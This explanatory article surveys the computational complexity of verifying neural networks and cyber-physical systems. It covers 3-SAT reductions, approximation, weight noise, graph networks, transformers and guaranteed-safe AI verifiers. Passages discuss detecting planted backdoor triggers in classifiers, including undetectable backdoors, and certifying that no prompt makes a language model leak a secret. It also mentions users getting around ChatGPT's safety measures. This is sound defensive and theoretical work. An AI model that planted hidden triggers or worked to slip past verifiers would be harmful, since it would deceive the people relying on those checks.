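# Computational complexity of verifying neural networks and large cyber-physical systems

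## What does it mean to verify a network or a system, and how is the cost measured?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves acceptably in every case its designers allow for. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips and some kinds of software. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks and to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical, such as a car, an aircraft or a power grid. There are infinitely or astronomically many cases, so a proof has to cover them without checking each one. Complexity theory is the part of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems like this take to solve.

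### The question, and why testing does not answer it

Write N for a neural network, X for the set of inputs it may receive and Y for the set of acceptable outputs. The verification question is then:

*For every input x in X, is N(x) in Y?*

The choice of X and Y is the specification. Theorists have studied ReLU networks the most. Each neuron in these networks computes max(0, weighted sum plus bias). Their input space divides into linear regions, and within each region the output is a single linear function of the input.

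Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a toy example with two inputs and three hidden neurons:

N(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

The input (3, 2) gives 3.049, (4, 9) gives 9.026 and (4, 93) gives 92.79, so the network seems to return roughly the larger of its two inputs. Suppose an engineer wants the output to stay at or below 10.25 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10. Then X is the square of allowed inputs, and Y is every number up to 10.25. The answer to the verification question is no, because at (10, 0) the network returns 10.853. But the inputs that push the output above 10.25 fill a thin triangle in one corner, less than 0.2 per cent of the square, and a thousand random test inputs would all miss it about one time in six.

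A proof can instead use the corners of the network's linear regions. This network has three such regions inside the square, with five corners between them. A linear function on a polygon takes its highest value at a corner, so computing the output at those five points finds the violation and also proves that no input in the square gives an output above 10.853. This network has only three neurons, however, and larger networks can have far too many regions to list.

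Testing has the same weakness on real systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. They accept that a million miles of driving without an intervention is evidence of a low failure rate, but this inference assumes that future driving conditions will resemble past ones. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them.

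Some of what people want from a network does not fit the form above. As Bollig points out, nobody can write down which pictures show a dog, and the network would hardly be needed if someone could. People can write down more limited requirements. A classifier should be robust, meaning that small changes to an image do not change its label. A network that decides on loans should give the same answer to two applicants who differ only in gender. A small network that replaces a large one should agree with it on every input of interest. For robustness, the set X is often a box containing all images whose pixel values each lie within some small distance of those of a given image.

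### A network, a loop, an action

Verifying a network on its own shows only what it can output, which is often not what people care about. For example, one can prove that a network steering a car never outputs a steering angle beyond 30 degrees, but the car may still leave the road.

Any claim about behaviour on the road requires verifying the closed loop of policy and environment. The policy π, here the network, chooses an action in each state. A world model f describes mathematically how actions change the environment. From state s, the system moves to f(s, π(s), w), where w is whatever the policy does not control, such as wind or other drivers. Verifying the loop means determining whether the state stays within a safe set at every time step, from every allowed starting state and for every sequence of disturbances w. This is considerably harder than verifying the network alone. *Iterated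 Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) treats the case in which one step of the loop is a network N. Verifying k steps then means verifying N applied k times, so the difficulty grows with k even when N is tiny.

A far smaller question concerns one action in one state. The car is here, at this speed, and the policy proposes this steering angle a. Does f(s, a, w) meet the specification for every w? The policy has dropped out of the formula. It might choose something terrible in some other state, but the car is not in that state. (Making sure that an acceptable action now does not lead somewhere with no acceptable actions left takes more work.)

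Single outputs of this kind matter a great deal in guaranteed-safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in a 2024 paper. These approaches combine a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof that others can audit, that the system or its output satisfies the specification relative to the world model. An output is released only after the verifier approves it. The scheme is therefore usable only if the verifier finishes in time. Otherwise there is no guarantee, and the operator must either leave the system idle or run it unverified. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that proving even simple properties of ordinary software currently takes a lot of highly specialised labour.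 They hope that AI can do much of it, and they suggest making verification easier by checking outputs over shorter time horizons, though critics dispute how far the programme can go.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is *sound* if it never calls an unsafe system safe. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every case correctly. A program that always answers "cannot tell" is sound. Testing is unsound if one takes passing every test to mean that the system is safe.

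Some methods between these extremes are sound and useful, though incomplete. One of the simplest bounds each neuron separately. When both inputs range from 0 to 10, the three hidden neurons in Bollig's example reach at most 5.3, 11.3 and 10.3, so the output cannot exceed 20.825. This bound is correct and takes only a handful of multiplications, but it is loose because the method ignores the fact that the second neuron reaches its maximum only where the third outputs zero. The method can therefore confirm that the output stays below 25, but it cannot determine whether the output stays below 11, although it does. Checking every corner of every linear region would settle the question, but the computation required rises steeply with the size of the network. Because a safety guarantee requires soundness, methods usually gain speed by giving up some completeness instead.

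### Measuring the cost

Complexity theorists measure cost by how the number of steps grows with the size n of the input, which for verification is the written-out network together with its specification. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps. Finding the shortest route between two towns on a road map is in P. Exponential growth is much faster. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, or about forty trillion years at a billion steps per second.

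NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short, quickly checkable certificates. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. But a list of the 300 names serves as a certificate, because anyone can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) defines a problem as being in NP if an instance w has the answer yes exactly when some string y, no longer than |w|ᵏ for a fixed k, passes a polynomial-time check R(w, y).

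In coNP, no-answers have short certificates. For example, a list of 300 users who are all friends with one another refutes the claim that no such group exists. If the claim is true, no comparably short proof of it is known in general.

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of P, NP and coNP. Board games provide familiar examples, such as deciding whether the player to move can force a win from a given Reversi position on an n-by-n board. A computer can explore one line of play after another, reusing the same memory each time. A yes-answer has no obvious short certificate, because a winning strategy needs a reply to every move the opponent might make.

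To show that a problem A is at least as hard as a problem B, theorists use a *reduction*, a quick translation of every instance of B into an instance of A with the same answer. For example, the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match can be reduced to the problem of fitting exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once. Each country becomes an exam, and each border becomes a student who takes both countries' exams. A timetable exists exactly when a colouring does, so a fast method for timetables would also be a fast method for maps. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard, in this sense, as every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP.

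Many reductions start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula joins clauses with AND, and each clause joins three variables or their negations with OR. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT or proved that none exists. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs time exponential in its number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives a running time for the new algorithm that is still far above any polynomial.

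All of this concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, no algorithm is fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem, but some algorithm may still be fast on nearly every instance that arises in practice. Schools manage to timetable their exams, for example, even though the general problem is NP-hard. Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that algorithms for satisfiability have improved so much that people now rarely encounter an instance they cannot solve unless they look for one. Only experience can show whether verification is similarly easy for the networks that people want to verify.

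### Finding a certificate and checking it

As the 300 friends example shows, finding a certificate can take an enormous amount of computation even when checking it is trivial. The same is true of mathematical proofs. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Checking a formal proof is already fast. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People have to trust that code, but they don't need to understand the proof or the system that found it.

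For neural networks, the two possible verdicts differ greatly in this respect. An unsafe input is a short certificate of unsafety. Running the toy network on (10, 0) gives 10.853, which proves the network unsafe no matter how the input was found. Inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but Bournez and colleagues use a classical result for piecewise-linear systems to guarantee that if an unsafe input exists, then one exists that is short enough to write down. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes another form of the certificate, which records which neurons are active and which constraint fails. The rest of the check is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve in polynomial time.

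Tools for verifying networks therefore check whether there is an x in X for which N(x) is outside Y. For ReLU networks, with X and Y given by linear inequalities, this problem is NP-complete, and the original problem of deciding whether N(x) is in Y for every x in X is coNP-complete. Bollig's notes contain proofs of both results.

No known kind of safety certificate is comparably short for every safe network. Finding that a million inputs are safe doesn't prove that the next one is. The five corners were enough for three neurons, and many larger networks may also have short safety proofs, but a list of corners grows with the number of linear regions. If every safe network had a short certificate that a computer could check quickly, then every problem in coNP would have short certificates for its yes-answers, and NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists doubt that they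 are. A proof that NP and coNP differ would also show that P and NP differ, because if P equalled NP then NP would equal coNP.

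## Why is it NP-hard to verify a ReLU network?

Finding an unsafe input is NP-hard, although checking whether a given input is unsafe takes only one run of the network. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. It turns any 3-SAT formula into a network and a specification so that an unsafe input exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

### A network that counts satisfied clauses

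A *literal* is a variable or its negation. The clause (a OR NOT b OR c) is false only when a is false, b is true and c is false, so it is easy to satisfy on its own. 3-SAT is hard because the clauses share variables, and a value that satisfies one clause may make a literal in another clause false.

Wurm gives a version of the reduction that needs only one output and allows unrestricted inputs. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network has n inputs, one per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Inputs can also take values such as 0.7 or −12, which correspond to neither true nor false, so the proof has to show that allowing these values doesn't affect the reduction's correctness.

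In the first hidden layer, each variable a gets four neurons. Together they produce one value for the literal a and one for the literal NOT a, where z is the input for a:

value of a = 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)

value of NOT a = 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z)

| Input z | Value of a | Value of NOT a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 0 |

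Both values always lie between 0 and 1, and at most one of them is positive.

The second hidden layer has two neurons per clause. If s is the sum of the clause's three literal values, these neurons compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 1). Their difference is s when s is at most 1, and 1 when s is larger. Without this cap, a clause with three true literals would count three times. A last neuron adds up the clause values. The network has 4n + 2m + 1 neurons besides the inputs, and a program can construct it in time proportional to the length of the formula.

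When every input is 0 or 1, each satisfied clause contributes 1 and each violated clause contributes 0, so the output is the number of satisfied clauses.

Any other input can be rounded by sending coordinates above ½ to 1 and the rest to 0. If a clause is false after rounding, all three of its literals are false. If one of them is a, then z was at most ½, so a already had value 0 before rounding. If one of them is NOT a, then z was above ½, so NOT a already had value 0. The clause therefore contributed nothing before rounding. Every other clause contributes at most 1 before rounding and exactly 1 afterwards, so rounding never lowers the output.

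The highest output over all real inputs is therefore the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. This maximum is m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 if it is not. A verifier that decides whether the output always stays below m thus decides whether the formula is unsatisfiable.

### Eight clauses on three variables

Three variables can form eight different clauses that use each variable once, from (a OR b OR c) to (NOT a OR NOT b OR NOT c). The formula that joins all eight with AND is unsatisfiable because every assignment violates exactly one clause. For example, setting all three variables to true violates only the last clause.

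Its network has 12 + 16 + 1 = 29 neurons. The output is 7 at each of the eight 0/1 inputs, 6.6 at (1, 1, 0.8) and 0 at (½, ½, ½), and by the rounding argument it never exceeds 7. The specification "the output stays below 8" is true exactly because no assignment satisfies all eight clauses.

Now we delete the clause (a OR b OR c). The only assignment that violated it makes every variable false, and that assignment satisfies the seven remaining clauses. The new network has 27 neurons. At (0, 0, 0) it outputs 7, the maximum for seven clauses, so the property "the output stays below 7" is false. It outputs 6 at the other seven 0/1 inputs, so a tester who missed (0, 0, 0) would see no sign of the violation.

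The full set of eight clauses also shows the limits of fast verification methods. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a verifier bounds each neuron separately, as in the earlier example with three neurons. It computes that ReLU(s) can reach 3 in each clause but does not account for ReLU(s − 1) being 2 when that happens, so its upper bound on the output is 24. A better method that included the cap of 1 on each clause would still give a bound of 8. Each clause can reach 1 on its own, so the verifier has to account for the variables the clauses share to show that they cannot all reach 1 together.

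### Guessing which neurons are active

Finding an unsafe input is thus at least as hard as 3-SAT. The problem is also in NP, so it is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) proves membership in NP with the kind of certificate mentioned earlier, a list of which neurons are active.

For a neuron whose weighted sum plus bias is t and whose output is y, the constraints are y = t and t ≥ 0 if the list marks it as active, or y = 0 and t ≤ 0 if the list marks it as inactive. These constraints are linear, and so are the conditions for an allowed input and an unacceptable output. Linear programming can therefore determine in polynomial time whether any input meets all of them.

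There are 2²⁹ such lists for the 29-neuron network, about 537 million, and each additional neuron doubles the number, but membership in NP requires only that one list can be checked quickly. Sälzer and Lange note that if the number of ReLU neurons is fixed, one can try every list in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. The difficulty therefore comes from choosing whether each neuron is active or inactive, not from the infinite number of possible inputs.

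### The first proof and its repair

Sälzer and Lange were repairing an earlier proof. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a verifier that could handle networks about ten times larger than previous tools, and they argued in an appendix that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the claim, but they found one gap in the proof that the problem is in NP and another in the proof that it is NP-hard.

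To prove membership in NP, Katz and colleagues used the unsafe input itself as the certificate. This works only if some unsafe input has polynomial length, which they did not show. Using a list with one entry per neuron as the certificate instead avoids the problem. Sälzer and Lange (2022) later supplied the missing argument in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Once the list is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program with rational coefficients, and if such a program has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length.

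The eight clauses expose the gap in the other half. Katz and colleagues computed the value of a clause as 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s adds up the inputs directly and 1 − x stands for NOT x. This is correct for inputs of 0 and 1. But if every input is ½, then s is 1.5 in every clause, all eight clauses count as satisfied, and the output is 8 although the formula is unsatisfiable. Katz and colleagues knew that they had to exclude such inputs. They added a filter for each input x, with ε a very small number:

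ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

They required this value to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 would pass. In fact x = ½ gives 0 and passes, as does every other number between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced the filter with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

and required it to equal zero, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the filter in a slightly different way in an extended version of their paper, and Bollig uses the Sälzer and Lange version as the textbook proof. Wurm's network needs no filter, because at ½ a variable and its negation both get the value 0, whereas in the 2017 construction both get ½.

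### One hidden layer and one output

Networks with one hidden layer, one fewer than Wurm's, are no easier to verify in the worst case. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, Sälzer and Lange also built a network with a single output and a single hidden layer of 2n + m neurons, which takes inputs between 0 and 1. For each variable, the network adds the input's distance from ½, which two ReLU neurons can compute. This distance reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. For each clause, the network subtracts ReLU(1 − s), which is 1 if a 0/1 input violates the clause and 0 if it satisfies it. The output reaches n/2 exactly when the inputs are all 0 or 1 and satisfy every clause. For the eight clauses, this network has 14 hidden neurons, and its output never exceeds 0.5, while a satisfying assignment would have given 1.5.

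Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved a more general result by a different method. They start from a graph problem that is also NP-complete. Given a graph whose edges have whole-number weights, which may be negative, the problem is to decide whether the vertices can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The corresponding network has one input per vertex and outputs the sum, over all edges, of the edge's weight times |xᵢ − xⱼ|. Two ReLU neurons compute each absolute value.

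For example, a triangle could have edges of weight 2 between vertices 1 and 2, −1 between vertices 2 and 3, and −3 between vertices 1 and 3. Separating vertex 2 from the others cuts edges with a total weight of 2 − 1 = 1, and the corresponding input (0, 1, 0) gives an output of 1. An input with values between 0 and 1 gives a weighted average of the results of different splits. The input (0, 1, 0.4) gives 0.2, which is 0.6 times the 1 from separating vertex 2, plus 0.4 times the −1 from separating vertex 1. So if no split has a positive weight, no input gives a positive output.

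This network has no biases, so shrinking the input shrinks the output in proportion. The input (0, 0.001, 0) still gives a positive output of 0.001. If a violation exists anywhere, there is another one as close to the origin as one likes, and by adding biases one can move it close to any other point instead. Froese and colleagues conclude that the problem is coNP-hard for every set of allowed inputs that contains a small ball, and for every threshold on the output. This matters for robustness, where the allowed inputs often form a tiny box around one image. A smaller box may well help in practice, but it does not remove the worst case. (Froese and colleagues describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as open before their work, though Sälzer and Lange had already settled it for inputs between 0 and 1.)

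### Why proving safety is coNP-complete

An engineer usually hopes that no unsafe input exists. In Wurm's reduction, the network is safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and swapping yes and no turns an NP-complete problem into a coNP-complete one. Bournez and colleagues point out that complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN answer this coNP-complete question.

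The swap changes the certificates but not the running time, because an algorithm that answers one question also answers the other. For the 27-neuron network, the input (0, 0, 0) is a sufficient certificate. For the 29-neuron network, a certificate has to prove that eight clauses contradict one another. That proof is short because it only has to note that every assignment violates one of the clauses, but large unsatisfiable formulas often have no such pattern.

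### What this does not say about trained networks

The networks in these proofs were built by encoding logical formulas as weights, not by training. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the networks that steer cars or label images are hard to verify.

Verifying a ReLU network remains hard even when a small random error disturbs every weight and bias, as Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time that is polynomial in the size of the network and the inverse of the noise level for every starting network. The hardness therefore does not depend on exact weights such as ½ and 1, which training would hardly ever produce. However, the proof adds noise to a network built from a formula, and trained networks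 are not made that way. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, consider it unclear which assumptions about a network's structure would avoid the hardness, and whether trained networks satisfy them.

Some trained networks can be verified in practice even though the problem is NP-hard. Katz and colleagues expected their verifier to perform badly in the worst case, but found that it could ignore many of the neurons during its search. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, and therefore about 10⁹⁰ possible lists of active neurons, but the verifier still proved several properties of the networks.

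More recent figures come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Its organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 tasks for each of six trained convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, about 5 per cent overall, though the rate went as high as 14.33 per cent. These networks are probably easier to verify than most, because their developers trained them with a method intended to make robustness provable. Even so, the organisers call complete verification a major bottleneck for work on such networks. A timeout doesn't show whether a task is hard for every verifier or only for α,β-CROWN.

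## Which changes to the question make verification easier or harder?

The results so far concern whether some allowed input makes a ReLU network with known weights produce an unacceptable output. Engineers often face a slightly different problem. They might need only an approximate answer, suspect that someone has hidden a backdoor in the network, or be working with a transformer. Few of these changes make verification easier, and several make it much harder.

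### Networks that are easy to verify

If every neuron outputs its weighted sum plus bias unchanged, the network is a single linear function. Verification then doesn't have to consider which neurons are active or inactive, so linear programming can solve the problem in polynomial time. However, such a network can compute only what a single layer could, so it has little practical use.

A verifier can quickly prove that the output of an input-convex network never falls below a threshold. These are ReLU networks with no negative weights after the first layer, which makes their output a convex, bowl-shaped function of the input. A linear program can find the lowest output. It replaces each neuron's output with a variable that must be at least 0 and at least the neuron's weighted sum plus bias. Minimising the network's output then pushes each variable down to the larger of these two values, which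 is the neuron's true output.

Proving that the output never rises above a threshold is harder. Soltanalian considers the earlier graph network with every edge weight set to 1. This network is input-convex, but its highest output for inputs between 0 and 1 is the largest number of edges that any split of the vertices can cut, which is NP-hard to compute. Froese and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for a related quantity, the largest change in an input-convex network's output per unit of total change in its inputs. This quantity can be used to guarantee robustness, but it does not answer every verification question.

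### Approximate answers

Froese and colleagues proved that even approximating the maximum output of a general ReLU network within any constant factor is NP-hard. The earlier triangle with edge weights 2, −1 and −3 illustrates why. Its network has a maximum of 1 on inputs between 0 and 1, but the maximum is 0 if the first weight is 1 instead of 2. An estimate within a factor of 1,000 would have to be at least 0.001 in the first case and exactly 0 in the second. It would therefore reveal whether any split of the graph has a positive total weight, and deciding that is NP-complete.

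This argument relies on the maximum sometimes being zero, but estimating a large maximum can also be hard. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Soltanalian translates a formula with m clauses into a network whose maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. Estimating this maximum to within 5 per cent is therefore NP-hard.

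The verifier could also be allowed a fixed margin of error. In the version that Bournez and colleagues study, it must report a violation if some output comes within δ of the unacceptable region, and no violation if every output stays more than 2δ away. If the closest output is between δ and 2δ away, either answer is acceptable. This version is still NP-complete for ReLU networks.

For networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, though, a margin of error makes a great difference. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, showed that an algorithm for exact verification of these networks exists if and only if one exists for deciding every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski posed the latter problem in the 1950s,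 and it was still open when they wrote. With a margin of error, verifying these networks is NP-complete, so it is no harder in this sense than verifying ReLU networks.

### Noise on the weights

Soltanalian proved that a little random noise on the weights does not make ReLU verification easy. This is a result in smoothed analysis, where an adversary chooses the worst instance it can, random noise disturbs every number in it, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Smoothed analysis explains why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice although it is slow on some contrived instances.

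Soltanalian's proof relies on the gap between m/3 and 0.3m. A threshold halfway between them is at least m/60 away from the maximum, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. The combined effect of the noise grows with m because the number of weights does, but it shifts the output by less than m/100 on average. The chance that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 1 in 2,900 for 64 clauses and falls quickly as m grows. A verifier that was fast on noisy networks could therefore solve the original problem about formulas. The proof would not work if unsatisfiable formulas violated only one clause no matter how many they contained, because the gap would then stay the same size while the effect of the noise grew.

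The resulting algorithm for formulas would be randomised, because it has to generate the noise. Soltanalian therefore has to assume that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third. This assumption implies that P and NP differ, and the two statements are equivalent if BPP equals P, as most theorists expect.

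### Which quantifiers occur, and whether the unknowns multiply

Wurm explains much of the variation between verification problems by writing them in a common form:

*Q₁ p, Q₂ x: the output of Nₚ on x meets a given condition.*

Here x is an input, and p is a change, such as a sticker on a road sign or an error in the weights. Q₁ and Q₂ each stand for "there is" or "for every". The difficulty depends on whether the two quantifiers differ and whether unknowns are multiplied together.

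A property with two quantifiers of the same kind is no harder to verify than a property with one. For example, to check the earlier requirement that a network deciding on loans ignore gender, a verifier can run two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network. This problem is therefore coNP-complete, like ordinary verification. The same is true of checking that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises, or that the output does not depend on a secret part of the input.

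A backdoored image classifier behaves normally unless a picture contains a trigger, such as a small patch with particular pixel values, in which case it always outputs the attacker's chosen label. Detecting the backdoor means deciding whether *there is* a patch such that *for every* image carrying it, the network outputs that label. Checking a proposed patch requires verifying the network on all those images, so the patch alone is not a quickly checkable certificate. Problems with this pair of quantifiers make up Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whose first level is NP. Wurm proved that detecting a trigger is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if each pixel in the patch has finitely many possible values. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no method can settle every case with a polynomial number of calls to an ordinary verifier.

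Some detection tools search over continuous pixel values instead, which can produce false alarms. In Wurm's 3-SAT network, an input of ½ gives both a variable and its negation the value 0. The clause (u OR NOT u OR u) is always true, so the network outputs 1 whether u is 0 or 1. But at u = ½ it outputs 0, and a continuous search may report this as a trigger even though an attacker limited to 0 and 1 could not use it. Wurm suggests this may be why such tools sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient method can detect.

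In all these problems the weights are known, so the constraints are linear once one has chosen which neurons are active. But analog chips store weights only approximately, so one may ask whether some weights within the chip's tolerances and some input together produce an unacceptable output. Both quantifiers are "there is", but the problem is harder because unknown weights in successive layers multiply each other. For example, if the number 1 passes through two successive linear neurons that share an uncertain weight w, the output is w². If 2 is the only unacceptable output, the only dangerous positive weight is √2, and one cannot write out its infinitely many digits as a certificate.

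The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Its complexity class, ∃ℝ, lies between NP and PSPACE. Wurm proved that finding a dangerous combination of weights and input is ∃ℝ-complete, even for purely linear networks, which are otherwise easy to verify. Shrinking the tolerances as the network grows does not make the problem easier. The proof requires some weights to occur in two places, as weights in convolutional networks do, and the case in which each weight occurs only once is open. Faults that leave each weight with finitely many possible values, such as bit flips in digital memory, are easier to handle in theory, because one can guess the faulty weights along with the active neurons, which puts the problem back in NP. Soltanalian's noise, by contrast, is added before verification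 begins, and the verifier knows the resulting weights.

### Counting unsafe inputs

Someone choosing between two unsafe networks may want to know how many unsafe inputs each one has. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting them exactly is #P-complete. The class #P consists of the problems of counting the certificates for an instance of an NP problem. In Wurm's network, for example, the number of 0/1 inputs that produce the output m equals the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. If inputs can be any real numbers, the corresponding problem is to measure the volume of the unsafe region, which *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also classes as #P-hard.

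Counting the unsafe inputs is probably much harder than finding one. Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time algorithm that could look up such counts could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which includes backdoor detection.

Approximation is more useful here than it was for the maximum. About ten thousand random inputs are enough to estimate the unsafe share to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, however large the network. Marzari and colleagues also offer a randomised method for finding a probabilistic bound on the count. But sampling of this kind cannot distinguish a share of zero from a share of one in a billion, which a proof of safety must do.

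### When violations take too long to write down

Every unsafe ReLU network has a short certificate proving that it is unsafe, but in some variants of the verification problem, the description of a violation can be exponentially longer than the problem itself.

Computers round numbers, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not apply to the network as it runs. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, showed that verifying a network whose weights are already rounded to the machine's precision is still NP-complete, because an unsafe input is then a short list of bits. For fixed-point numbers, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete only if the precision is a separate part of the input, so that a few characters can call for million-bit numbers, and the specification can refer to individual bits. An algorithm can then read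 the numbers bit by bit and keep only the carries in memory. Alsmann and colleagues think many people have misread an earlier PSPACE-hardness result as showing that rounding itself makes verification harder.

The time limit has a similar effect. Bournez and colleagues consider a ReLU network with at most four neurons per layer that repeatedly receives its own output as input. They ask whether its state can enter a given region within T steps. This is NP-complete if T is written in unary, as T tally marks, because a certificate can then be as long as the run. It is NEXP-complete if T is written in binary, where NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponentially long certificates. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

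The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited memory tape. The bits on the tape become the base-4 digits of a single number, with the digit 1 standing for 0 and the digit 3 for 1. Numbers that begin with 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and those that begin with 3 lie between 0.75 and 1. The gap between these ranges allows a ReLU network, whose output varies continuously with its input, to read the first digit. Most inputs in the allowed box contain other digits and do not represent a tape, so one of the network's four outputs permanently marks any run that reads an invalid digit. Whether the network ever enters the region then depends on whether the machine ever halts, which Turing proved undecidable.

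This requires numbers with unlimited digits. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes that a recurrent network whose state is D numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states. The problem is therefore decidable on real hardware, but even four 32-bit numbers allow about 3 × 10³⁸ states.

Graph neural networks take a graph, such as a molecule, as input, and each node updates its value using those of its neighbours. Verifying them is PSPACE-complete when they use rounded numbers, as Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) show in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*. Some of these networks also give every node a summary of the whole graph, called a global readout. Deciding whether a violation exists is then NEXP-complete, according to *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025).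 The complexity probably differs because a node without a readout depends only on its surroundings, which an algorithm can explore one branch at a time.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, can process texts of varying length. If the length has no limit, even deciding whether a transformer accepts any text at all is extremely hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete for a simplified kind of transformer, in which each position in the text attends only to the single position with the highest score. EXPSPACE is like PSPACE but allows exponential rather than polynomial memory. EXPSPACE-complete problems, like NEXP-complete ones, provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

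The difficulty comes from counters. A small transformer can check that a text contains the blocks 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, because it can use attention to compare each block with the previous one and test whether the number has gone up by one. With n-bit blocks, an accepted text must contain 2ⁿ of them. By stacking rows of such blocks, Bergsträßer and colleagues built transformers of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10.

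Without a limit on numerical precision, verification can be undecidable. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves this for transformers with the usual softmax attention and only two attention layers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) reports that almost all such questions are undecidable for transformers with both an encoder and a decoder.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) may be closer to practice, because language models in use have limited precision and a maximum prompt length. It studies whether any prompt up to a given length makes a model reveal a secret. If the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, certifying that no prompt does so is coNP-complete. If the model's words are sampled at random, the goal may instead be to certify that no prompt reveals the secret with a probability above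 1 per cent. Even checking one suspicious prompt can then require counting the random choices that lead to a leak. Certifying all prompts up to the given length is complete for coNP^PP, a class that combines "for every" with counting.

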